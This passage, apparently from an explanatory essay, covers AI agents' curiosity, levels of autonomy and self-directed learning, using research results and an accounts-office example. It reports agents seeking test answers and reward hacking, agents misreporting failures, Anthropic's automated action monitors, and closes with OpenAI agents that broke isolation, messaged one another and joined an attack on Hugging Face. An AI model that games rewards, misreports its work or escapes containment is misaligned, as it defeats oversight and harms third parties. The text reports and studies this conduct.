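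Training data had a less consistent effect. Engländer and colleagues trained one version of Command A on a broad range of terminal tasks and another only on AppWorld tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained version succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). The researchers infer that narrow training suppresses environmental curiosity. However, on SWE-Bench, a version trained only on bug-fixing used the planted solution more often than the broadly trained one (21.5% against 14.8%). The researchers don't report how often Command A used planted solutions before this training, so they can't show that training made it do so less.

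Three methods of training agents to have this tendency failed to raise interaction rates. The first selected training examples whose opening steps showed curiosity. The second made files disappear and reappear partway through the examples, to simulate a changing environment. The third inserted misleading steps that the agent had to recover from, without training it to imitate those steps.

The researchers hypothesize that in ordinary training examples the tools nearly always return what the expert's plan called for, so a model learns to fetch expected information and gets no practice with surprises. This is plausible but untested. All three attempts also relied on imitating examples. They didn't try rewarding an agent for what its exploration makes possible later, as the LaMer method does.

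### Whether the agents were declining to cheat

An agent might leave a ready-made solution unused because using it seems like cheating, much as an honest student might ignore an answer sheet found in the exam room. The prompts also told the agents to complete the task "all by yourself", which could lead a cautious model to avoid such a solution.

Engländer and colleagues looked at runs in which the agent saw the solution but didn't interact with it. They had GLM-4.7 read the three turns of reasoning and actions that followed each discovery. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap. Agents stated a preference for their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs (gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench). In over 96% of these runs on SWE-Bench, the agent didn't mention the solution.

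The researchers checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found its supporting evidence correct every time. But written reasoning can leave out what influenced a choice, and the judge was one of the models under test. The results also vary more than the paper's main text suggests. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution without planning to use it in 44.6% of the runs where it passed over the solution, so it had often noticed the file.

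Renaming the file is a check that doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. An agent that avoided solution.sh out of honesty should have been more willing to open README.md, which programmers routinely read. On Terminal-Bench, the interaction rates for the two filenames were almost identical, 37.1% and 37.5%.

The researchers also tested whether gpt-oss-120b could use a solution when it was pointed out. With the solution in the task prompt, the agent completed 76.25% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 44.5% without any solution. This rules out inability as the main explanation, but the agent might still have ignored solutions it found out of honesty, because a user who supplies an answer has given permission to use it. To test honesty better, the researchers sent a message when the file first appeared, asking the agent to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The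 message gave no explicit permission to use the file, but the rate at which the agent interacted with it rose from 37.12% to 53.33%.

For these models, failing to recognise the file's relevance is a better explanation than declining to cheat. Engländer and colleagues write in their discussion that agents "habitually decide to ignore" the information, but in their appendix that agents "simply do not register it as relevant". The second description fits the judge's findings better. It also makes "lack of curiosity" an uncertain diagnosis, since an agent that wanted to learn could still overlook one line in a long listing. The researchers had no human baseline, so we don't know how often a programmer with the same instructions would open the file.

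Honesty may matter more in newer models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) reports that nearly every newer model tested went looking for the answer on hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, and GPT models were not tested. If a model like Opus 4.8 left a planted solution alone, researchers couldn't tell whether it had overlooked the file or chosen not to use it. If one of the others opened the file, it might be trying to get a reward rather than following up a surprise. A better test for these models would plant something plainly legitimate, such as a colleague's note about a script that does half the job.

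### Newer models and evidence that contradicts them

Nobody appears to have repeated solution injection on the leading models of late 2026. Engländer and colleagues didn't test the strongest closed models of their own time, so we can't use their rates to estimate how often today's best agents would miss a planted solution. We also can't estimate this from near-perfect scores in games that call for exploration from the start. The nearest recent evidence comes from experiments in which agents meet something that contradicts their beliefs.

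Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, gave agents questions about biological datasets, then removed or reversed the evidence for the answer. In one run, they deleted the gene that identifies a certain type of cell from the data, then asked which gene identifies it. The agent remarked that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer. Across 18 questions, Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. They were right and responded properly to both the removal and the reversal only 41% of the time. Zhang and Li call the pattern "noticing without acting". In most of the earlier runs, by contrast, the judge found that the agents said nothing.

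An agent with good reason to trust its general knowledge may reasonably distrust an odd dataset, but these questions asked what the data showed. When the researchers hid the gene names on ten questions so that agents couldn't rely on what they remembered, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could respond to surprising evidence, but what they already knew made them less likely to do so. The same could happen in the accounts office, where an agent that knows haulage normally belongs under carriage might see six haulage entries under cost of goods and still code the seventh as carriage.

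Recent models show the problem to very different degrees in other tests. In 36.3% of qualifying episodes in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave identical assessments before and after their environment changed. For GPT-6-Luna, the figure was 65.6%. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), only 10 of 50 failures were mainly due to the agent not acting on a contradiction, 8 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 2 by GPT-5.5. *EurekaBench* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result from a simulated fusion reactor might be a numerical artifact, but did not test this by changing the relevant setting. These experiments differ too much to reveal a trend, but they do show that some strong models of 2026 still fail to follow up what they observe.

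### What a missed shortcut or warning costs

On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 55.9% of the time when the solution was available for it to find, and 81.7% when the researchers told it to run the solution file. The difference of about 26 percentage points roughly measures how much its success rate fell when it had to find the solution and recognize its value on its own.

Shortcuts at work are rarely labelled as such. Suppose the agent in the accounts office sees an unfamiliar script in a shared folder. Opening it takes a minute, and there is a 2% chance that it would save half an hour at every monthly close. The expected saving this month is only 0.6 minutes, so an agent that cares only about the present task should not open it. Over a year the expected saving is 7.2 minutes, so an employee who expects to stay should open it, provided they remember what they find.

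Ignoring early signs of error can be especially harmful, because later work builds on the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs from existing collections. The typical error entered 18% of the way through a run, and the typical delay before it became visible was 67% of the run's length. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These percentages don't measure how often agents miss warnings in general, because runs in which an agent caught its mistake would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

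In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the next 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Evidence of the mistake appeared on its screen twice. *Agon* (2026) describes a similar lapse by an automated research system. The system trained a robot policy that never touched its target in 1,280 episodes, but each episode was reported as completing normally and the system didn't notice the failure.

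A person checking an agent's work might not notice a problem if the agent doesn't mention its doubts. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs across 13 tasks in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after researchers altered what it was working from, though it had succeeded without the alteration. In 27 of these runs, the model never mentioned that anything might be wrong.

In the accounts office, the warning might be a line in January's import log that shows a £400 payment imported twice. An agent that checks it can delete the duplicate and correct the import rule. If the agent carries on without checking and the error recurs every month, the ledger will be wrong by £2,400 at the end of June, and someone will have to reopen six months of accounts.

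## What autonomy means for a system that learns

People use the word autonomy for working unsupervised, having authority to act, choosing goals, and directing one's own learning. A system can have a lot of one and very little of another. Suppose the agent in the accounts office does check the import log and finds the £400 payment that appears twice. Correcting it may take all evening, with the agent working unsupervised after everybody has gone home. The agent needs authority to delete an entry from the ledger. It chooses a goal when it decides to repair the import rule, which nobody asked it to do, and it directs its own learning when it finds out how import rules work.

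| | Works unsupervised | Has authority to act | Chooses its goals | Directs its own learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | For years | To switch the heating on and off | No | No |
| Builder with a fixed brief | For days | Within the drawings and the budget | No | Yes, where the job requires it |
| Doctoral student | Between meetings | Little, since even small purchases need a signature | Largely | Yes |
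| Agent that codes overnight | For a night | To change its own copy of the program | No | Partly, within the session |

A common definition of autonomy in robotics, quoted in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. A thermostat meets that definition better than a doctoral student does, even though the student chooses the research question. A builder can also direct their own learning while working toward someone else's goal. For example, a builder who has to fit a kitchen exactly as the drawing shows might find that the wall is old lath and plaster, and spend a morning learning how to hang cupboards on it.

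### Working long without supervision

The best-known measure in this area is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a human, that METR expects a model to complete half the time. It's easy to misread as the number of hours people can leave the model to work alone.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve for how success falls as tasks get longer. In a simple form,

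$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. When $t = h$ the probability is one half. If $\beta$ were 1 (an invented value), an agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of three hours or less.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure and reported a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Twelve hours is therefore the safer figure to quote, though the leading models of late 2026 probably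 have longer horizons.

An agent usually finishes a task several times faster than a person, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take the agent only two or three. An agent can also run for weeks without having a long horizon, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The horizon is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes under METR's earlier method. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

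The most important detail for learning on the job is that METR compares the agent with paid, experienced professionals who have never seen the project before. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, and says that someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Its tasks are also self-contained, with nearly complete instructions and automatic scoring. An agent with a 12-hour horizon is therefore comparable to a very capable temp who has just started, and the horizon doesn't measure how much the agent would improve over months on the job. The tasks do require some learning, because a typical long one involves debugging a system in which each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

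The 12-hour figure also applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for other kinds of work, including self-driving and general computer use, grew at similar rates but had very different lengths, so the figure may not hold for work such as bookkeeping.

Records of ordinary work come closer to measuring supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents in the first half of 2026. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with METR's longer horizons, because METR's agents work without human help but need to succeed only half the time, on tasks with clear instructions. Researchers' requests are often vaguer,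 and some interventions may have happened because the researchers changed their minds, not because the agent needed help.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that this figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much human work their output was equivalent to. Time that agents spend stuck in a loop would also count.

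### Authority to act

The overnight coding agent usually works on a separate copy of the program, and a person decides in the morning whether to use the result. Its company could let the same agent release the code to customers at 3 a.m., which would give it far more authority without making it any more capable.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as this kind of design decision. They define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and describe five levels based on the user's role. The last column below applies these levels to the office's monthly supplier payments.

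| Level | User's role | How the payments get made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk makes them, and calls on the agent to look up an invoice |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the invoices, and the clerk can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent makes them, and asks how the clerk wants to treat disputed invoices |
| 4 | Approver | The agent decides about disputed invoices, and asks only for a password or for approval of a large payment |
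| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everyone, and the clerk can only read the log or switch the agent off |

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on tools, so an agent that runs all day unsupervised but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. Authority in the everyday sense combines the two. A level 5 agent that can only read the ledger has less authority than a level 4 agent with access to the bank account. An older ten-level scale, which VentureBeat describes, includes an arrangement that the newer scale lacks. At its level 6, the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action and goes ahead if they don't, even if they are away.

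The levels also affect what an agent can learn. At level 3, the agent consults its user about preferences and expertise, and Feng and colleagues expect it to need a training period with that user. At level 4, it asks only when something blocks it. Posting the haulier's invoices to the wrong account doesn't block anything, so a level 4 agent could do it for a year without finding out. An agent with more authority can therefore have fewer conversations in which colleagues pass on what they know. But an agent with too little authority, such as one that can't post even to a practice ledger, can't learn by trying.

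Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's autonomy level by running it on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually adding user involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. An agent that passes alone is level 5, one that passes only once a user can approve or reject its actions is level 4, and so on. This fits badly with their own definition, under which a very capable agent has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the clerk about every invoice. That agent might still pass the whole test unaided. The procedure is a useful measure of how much help an agent needs, but a company that wants to know how much its agent may do would need to look at the agent's permissions.

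### Choosing goals

Researchers call an agent autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "end", if it sets its own goals and learns to reach them. Such an agent must be able to generate possible goals, choose between them, and judge whether it has succeeded. When work is slow, an autotelic agent in the accounts office might decide to forecast next month's carriage bill to within 5%. It would try several methods, then score its forecasts against the actual bill.

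Agents often set themselves subgoals that serve an assigned task, and these can easily be mistaken for goals of their own. An agent reconciling the March statement decides to find the missing £412.50 only because the reconciliation requires it. To tell the difference, someone could withdraw the assigned task and see whether the agent carries on. Voyager, the *Minecraft* agent, falls in between because it proposed its own tasks under a goal that people wrote. A doctoral student whose supervisor says "find something interesting about rivers" is in a similar position, though the student can also drop the topic.

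A workable standard is that a system chooses its own goal when it selects it from alternatives that nobody had ranked for it. A system can meet this standard even though people designed the process that generates its goals. People didn't design their own drives either. Most human goals grow out of evolution and upbringing, and we still say that the student chose the topic. Researchers have begun to test what language-model agents do when nobody assigns them a task, though at work somebody nearly always assigns one.

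### What the laboratories say about their own agents

AI companies use agents heavily to build new models, so their research departments are a good place to see how much of each kind of autonomy the best systems have. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Even the automated researcher that OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028 would work under human supervision.

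OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into categories of research work, using a list of tasks from the research group Epoch AI. High-level planning accounted for very few of the tokens. This is only limited evidence that people set the priorities, because a decision to abandon a line of research may take one sentence, while the code for an experiment may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's direct statement that people set them is better evidence.

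Eleven days later, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" refers to a level on Epoch AI's scale, which Anthropic uses to rate work. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. "Leads" means AL4, where AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

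An AL5 system would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. It would therefore need to choose its own goals, have the authority to act on them and work unsupervised. Anthropic says that none of its measured work is at AL5, but we can't tell from this which of these is missing. An agent that can find its own problems would fall short of AL5 if it weren't allowed to deploy its solutions, and so would an agent that is allowed to deploy them but never chooses the problem.

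Software does most of the supervision of AI agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August. One system checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases went to people.

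Both companies' figures are self-reported. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Anthropic built its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its September post says its own models made the ratings. This may still be better than surveying staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, warns that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', which would allow them to check the 26%. Until they do, the announcements are most credible where they are least flattering to the product, as when OpenAI admits how often people step in.

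People might keep choosing the research goals because they don't want to hand over that decision, or because agents choose badly. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* supports the second explanation. It reports that Claude can run a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed but remains much weaker at what Anthropic calls research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth solving. The first may also be true. A company could already let an agent pick its own projects and see how good its choices are.

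### Learning from observation and from action

An agent could work alone all week on problems it picked itself, with full access to the bank, and still depend on engineers for everything it learns. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik's March 2026 paper is mainly about this dependence and proposes an architecture to remove it.

The architecture starts from two kinds of learning. The first, System A, learns from observation. At six months, infants can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as people's, but by nine months, after seeing far more people, they have specialised in human faces without being rewarded for it. In machine learning, System A covers methods that hide part of the data and train a model to predict it, such as the next-token prediction used in pretraining. These methods scale well and find useful patterns, but they have no way to decide which data to look for next. They also have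 trouble telling causes from correlations. An agent that only reads old ledgers might notice that the warehouse's email always comes before the month's close, without learning whether the close depends on it.

System B learns from action. Infants, for example, progress from rolling to crawling to walking largely by trial and error. The machine learning equivalent is reinforcement learning, which can discover solutions nobody has demonstrated. But it often needs a vast number of attempts and a clearly specified reward, and most offices provide neither.

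Dupoux and colleagues argue that each system can make up for the other's weaknesses. System A can compress what the agent sees into a few useful features, predict the results of possible actions so that System B needs fewer real attempts, and supply prediction error as a reward for curiosity. System B can get better data for System A by turning the head, opening a file or running an experiment. Imitation needs both systems repeatedly. For example, a child who copies somebody tying a knot has to watch, work out how the other person's hand movements correspond to their own, try, and watch again. Robotics engineers often avoid having to match a person's movements to the robot's by steering the robot's arms themselves and recording the commands, but this limits how many skills a robot can pick up.

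Language models already learn in both ways, through pretraining (System A) and reinforcement learning (System B), but engineers decide when to switch from one to the other.

### Deciding when to learn, and how

System M, for "meta-control", would take over the engineers' decisions. It wouldn't process images or text itself. It would watch a few summary signals about how the other two systems are doing, and open or close the connections between them, the senses and an episodic memory (a store of particular past experiences). Dupoux and colleagues write it as a policy,

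$$\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$$

where $s^m$ is the internal state that System M monitors and $a^m$ is what it does about it. Some signals come from the learning itself, such as confidence, novelty, prediction error and the rate of improvement. In animals, others come from the body, such as hunger or pain, or from built-in detectors for things like faces and looming objects. In response, System M can select what the agent attends to, change what it is trying to optimise, or switch it between acting, learning and planning.

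Suppose the agent predicts the code for each invoice before a colleague confirms it, and is wrong 5% of the time. System M lets it post invoices from habit. Then the office changes its coding rule and the error rate jumps to 60%. Animals tend to explore after unexpected outcomes, and infants and monkeys decline a choice when they are uncertain. System M might likewise stop the agent from posting and send colleagues' new entries to System A. If the error rate falls to 30% and then 10%, watching is enough. If it stays at 60%, System M could switch on System B to try different codes in a practice ledger, or have the agent ask someone, as children do when they recognise that they don't understand. In the evening, System M could disconnect the incoming invoices and replay the day's surprises from memory, much as the mammalian brain does during sleep.

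The numbers and the order of the steps in this example are invented, because Dupoux and colleagues leave a full set of routing rules outside the scope of their paper. Those rules matter because a System M that followed only prediction error would run into the noisy TV problem. Prediction error and learning gain are both on the list of signals, but Dupoux and colleagues don't settle how System M should weigh the two.

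Surprisingly, System M itself doesn't learn in this proposal. Dupoux and colleagues suggest giving it a fixed table of rules, like an inherited instinct, for when to explore, plan and act. They concede that this may seem extreme, since people learn how to study at school, but reply that a fixed System M could still support learning from teachers and from imagination. It might, but a student who discovers that self-testing works better than rereading has changed when she switches between watching and doing. With a fixed System M, that change would have to be one more skill learned by System B, and the paper doesn't show that this would work.

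### An outer loop in place of engineers

If System M doesn't learn, something else has to produce its rules. Dupoux and colleagues propose optimisation at two levels, modelled on evolution and individual development. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{0:K},\, B_{0:K})$$

$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \mathrm{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \mathrm{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \mathrm{Env})$$

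Like a genetic code, $\phi$ determines the starting state of Systems A and B and the rules of System M. The inner loop represents one lifetime, in which A and B change over $K$ steps as they interact with the environment, while M stays fixed and controls how they change. The function $\mathcal{L}$ then scores the whole lifetime, with lower scores being better, and the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ and starts another life. In the accounts example, one life might be a simulated year in one office, and $\mathcal{L}$ would be lower for a $\phi$ whose agents quickly learn the habits of many different offices.

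The outer loop requires an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime gives it only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to need millions of simulated lives, each of which involves learning from millions of data points, for a total of at least a trillion. They suggest starting with simple environments and gradually making them more varied and less predictable, so that the three systems can develop together.

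People would still design the environments and write $\mathcal{L}$, which defines what counts as a successful life for the agent. The agent could decide what to study and how, but it would not choose its ultimate goals. It might still end up pursuing something other than those goals. Dupoux and colleagues point out that evolution selects for reproduction, while animals act on stand-ins such as play and appetite, which can lead to addiction. An agent that acts on internal signals like novelty could go wrong in a similar way. They therefore suggest that people should be able to audit and override System M.

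### What exists so far

Researchers have built many of the parts separately. MuZero and Dreamer combine a learned model of a game with planning, and reach superhuman play. Some learning systems select the examples they are least certain about, and others replay the experiences they predicted least accurately. In a 2017 experiment, a controller determined how much an agent simulated before acting. Language models can learn when to answer at once and when to search for longer, which is a small part of System M's role.

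Nobody has combined these parts into one system that directs its own learning. Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint and a conceptual sketch, and they report no experiments with it. They think fully autonomous learners of broad scope are probably decades away, but they don't base that estimate on any trend.

One test that Dupoux and colleagues propose is how many trials an agent needs to learn an unfamiliar video game, compared with a person. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that test, and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on nearly all of its levels, with fixed weights and no System M. Even allowing for help from its harness and possible practice on similar games, it did better than most people on something close to their measure of learning, although they would say that it learns essentially nothing once in use. Their objection now has to rest less on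 how fast such a system learns a new game and more on whether it plays any better a week later.

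## What agents do with goals of their own, and beyond the goals they are given

An agent playing ARC-AGI-3 starts with the goal of winning, which is given in its prompt. To find out what an agent would choose to learn, researchers have to offer it several goals without favouring any, then check what it knows afterwards. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) does this with a computer game about brewing potions.

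### Six potions and a surprise test

The player can brew six potions. Each needs two or four ingredients in a particular order, which the player has to discover. Some potions use basic ingredients, such as mushrooms and a frog, and others use potions that are already made. On each attempt the player picks a potion and then its ingredients, and the flask either fills or stays empty. After 12 practice attempts, two for each potion, the player has 144 attempts with a free choice of potion. The game awards no points and the instructions set no target. The game ends with a surprise test in which the player has to make every potion four times.

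The test separates learning from repeating a success. A player who finds one recipe early and uses it 144 times will succeed on every free attempt, but will know only one of the six recipes and score about 17% on the test.

The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times. Four were general models. Other researchers had trained the fifth, Centaur, further on psychology experiments so that it would behave like a human participant. The people didn't know about the test and earned nothing extra for learning recipes. The models played in text, with a record of all their earlier attempts in the context window.

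In the table, the spread of choices is the entropy (using natural logarithms) of how a player divided the free attempts among the potions. It is 0 for a player who always picks the same potion and about 1.79 for one who divides the attempts equally. All the figures are averages.

| Player | Success on free attempts (%) | Success on the test (%) | Picked the same potion again (%) | Spread of choices |
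|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40 | 64 | 54 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 99 | 53 | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87 | 22 | 93 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68 | 19 | 94 | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26 | 17 | 35 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 16 | 93 | 0.12 |
| *Reruns* | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning step by step | 79 | 100 | 30 | 1.70 |
| GPT-5, reasoning step by step | 99 | 32 | 98 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning step by step | 85 | 38 | 69 | 0.73 |
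| GPT-5.4, on the original web page | 27 | 18 | 84 | 0.30 |

People failed more often than GPT-5 during the free attempts and learned about three times as much. They tended to work out the recipes gradually and then rehearse them in rotation. In its median run, GPT-5 succeeded on 100% of its free attempts and 17% of the test, which is what a player who knew one of the six recipes would score. Molinaro and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, or exploiting a known solution to collect positive feedback. That seems a little harsh, since the only reward was a full flask and the rules didn't require more, but GPT-5 used hardly any of its 144 chances to find out how to make the other five potions.

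Claude Sonnet 4.5 also stuck to one potion, but usually without having learned to make it. In every run it favoured the first potion on the list, and in at least half of the runs it never brewed that potion. When the researchers turned the potions into acrobatic moves and kept the rest of the game the same, its test score rose from 16% to 36%, but it still picked the same move again 96% of the time.

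Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly everything, and it divided its attempts among the potions almost as evenly as people did. At least one language model of 2025 could therefore learn a whole set of skills within a session without being asked. Gemini's weights were fixed, like GPT-5's, so fixed weights alone can't explain the other models' poor results. Its results varied less than those of people, some of whom learned almost nothing while others learned every recipe.

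### How far to trust the potion results

GPT-5 played with its reasoning set to minimal, which may have held it back. To check this, the researchers had three models reason in up to 100 words before each choice. Qwen3 then tried more potions and doubled its test score, but GPT-5 relied even more on a single potion. The test was inconclusive because 100 words is much less than GPT-5 can produce at its higher settings. The researchers also left the reasoning out of the record that the model saw on later attempts. OpenAI found that discarding reasoning this way greatly lowered its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3.

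People had played with pictures on a screen, while the models played in text, so GPT-5.4, a newer model that can operate a web browser, played on a copy of the original web page at medium reasoning effort. It did worse than GPT-5 had in text, and often repeated the same choices even when they failed. However, a model that has trouble operating the page would also fail and repeat itself, so the result is weak evidence about how GPT-5.4 chooses goals. It is still unlikely, given this result, that the text format alone caused the gap between GPT models and people.

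Limited memory doesn't explain the models' narrow choices either. When the researchers cut the record to the last 12 to 120 attempts, most models brewed fewer potions correctly but hardly changed which ones they tried.

The models may also have understood the game differently. The prompt described it as one "where you create potions", and making the same potion 144 times fits that description. A person in a psychology study might guess that the researchers want to see some learning. Telling GPT-5 to behave like a student in such a study made almost no difference, which counts against this explanation. A better check would be to tell the model about the test in advance. If GPT-5 then learned all six recipes, we would know that it could learn them and hadn't chosen to. Molinaro and colleagues don't report such a condition, so their results are better evidence of what these models tend to do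 than of what they can do.

In a second game, the players did have an objective, which was to fill as many fishing nets as possible. A net could hold only one kind of animal, and switching to another kind meant losing the catch so far. People tend to stick with a kind after it has stopped being worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did this about as much as people, and GPT-5 did it more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 games, once in each. The researchers note that the human data for this game were public, so Gemini may have seen them in training.

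Companies have since replaced all of these models, and nobody seems to have run the potion game on the leading models of late 2026. Results ranged from 16% for Claude to 99% for Gemini, among models in use at about the same time, so a finding from any one model may not hold for language models in general.

### Agents with no task at all

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave an agent a folder of files and a notes file that persisted between runs, and had it set its own task at the start of each run. The system prompt encouraged it to be curious. When no user gave it a task, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, and several programs that check for perfect and square numbers. These are common exercises in the text that language models train on.

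The agent didn't look through its folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files. If it forgot to record a finished task, it was likely to propose the same one in the next run. It produced more varied tasks when the researchers had it write down the task, what it did and the outcome. A user could also steer it towards something newer, but it didn't save the advice, so the effect didn't last.

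The model was Qwen3-4B, which has one four-hundredth as many weights as the larger version of DeepSeek-V4. Nachkov and colleagues found that it also gave up too early on vague tasks set by a user, so its dull choices may come from a general weakness that larger models don't share. They describe this behavior but don't count how often it occurred, which makes comparison with other models harder still. LaMer training taught the same model to spend its first attempt gathering information, so its failure to explore here may be due as much to its training as to its size. Nachkov and colleagues suspect that nobody had ever trained it to come up with tasks.

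In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tried something similar with six of the leading models of mid-2025. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and ended each cycle by writing itself a note for the next. Szeider told the models in the prompt that they had no task and could do what they wanted. They could save notes and message a human operator, who replied but didn't usually start a conversation.

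GPT-5 and o3 gave themselves projects in all of their runs. One o3 agent used what it knew about ant colonies to design a variant of a route-finding algorithm. It wrote a program to test the design but had no way to run it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote philosophy about its own nature in every run. The other three models mostly did the same or ran experiments on themselves. In one of these experiments, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent incorrectly predicted its own first action in the next cycle, then replaced the prediction with a broader one about which type of action it would take.

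That run shows some elements of curiosity, because the agent made a prediction, tested it and revised it. But the revised prediction was broader and so easier to get right, which means the revision isn't evidence that the agent had come to know itself better. The set-up also encouraged the agents to look inward. They couldn't open files, search the web or run code, which left little to investigate apart from themselves and the operator. They also had some instructions, since the prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration". Szeider interprets the patterns as a product of the models' training data and doesn't claim that the agents were self-aware.

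In an August 2026 experiment described in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues told 20 models that they had some free time and gave them a command line and web access. Each model had 20 sessions of up to ten turns. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures, such as Mandelbrot sets, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weakest models got confused by the tools and stopped early. More capable models tended to use more turns (a correlation of 0.66) and cover more topics in a session (0.56).

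Stronger models do more when left alone, but it isn't clear that they learn more. Reading the news gives a model information it didn't have. But drawing a Mandelbrot set, like writing a prime-number checker, is a standard programming exercise, and the model probably already knows what the set will look like. Models that use tools well would also get through more topics in ten turns, whether or not they were more interested in them.

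Wang and colleagues also offered the models a choice between a short and a long version of the same job. The models chose the short version more often when the job was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. An agent with such preferences might choose to learn the interesting parts of a job and neglect the tedious ones, which make up much of the work in the accounts office.

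*Read and Ignore* (November 2026) comes closest to that office. Ten models had access to records from public services, and in some runs nobody told them what to do with the records. In these open-ended runs, the agents read beyond the introductory files 96.9% of the time, but produced something or chose a task of their own only 18.7% of the time. When explicitly asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the relevant records in only 50.0%. Giving an agent a task can therefore stop it from looking around, which would make it less likely to come across an account like "suspense 2".

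### Agents that went beyond their assignment

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did things they had not been instructed to do. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

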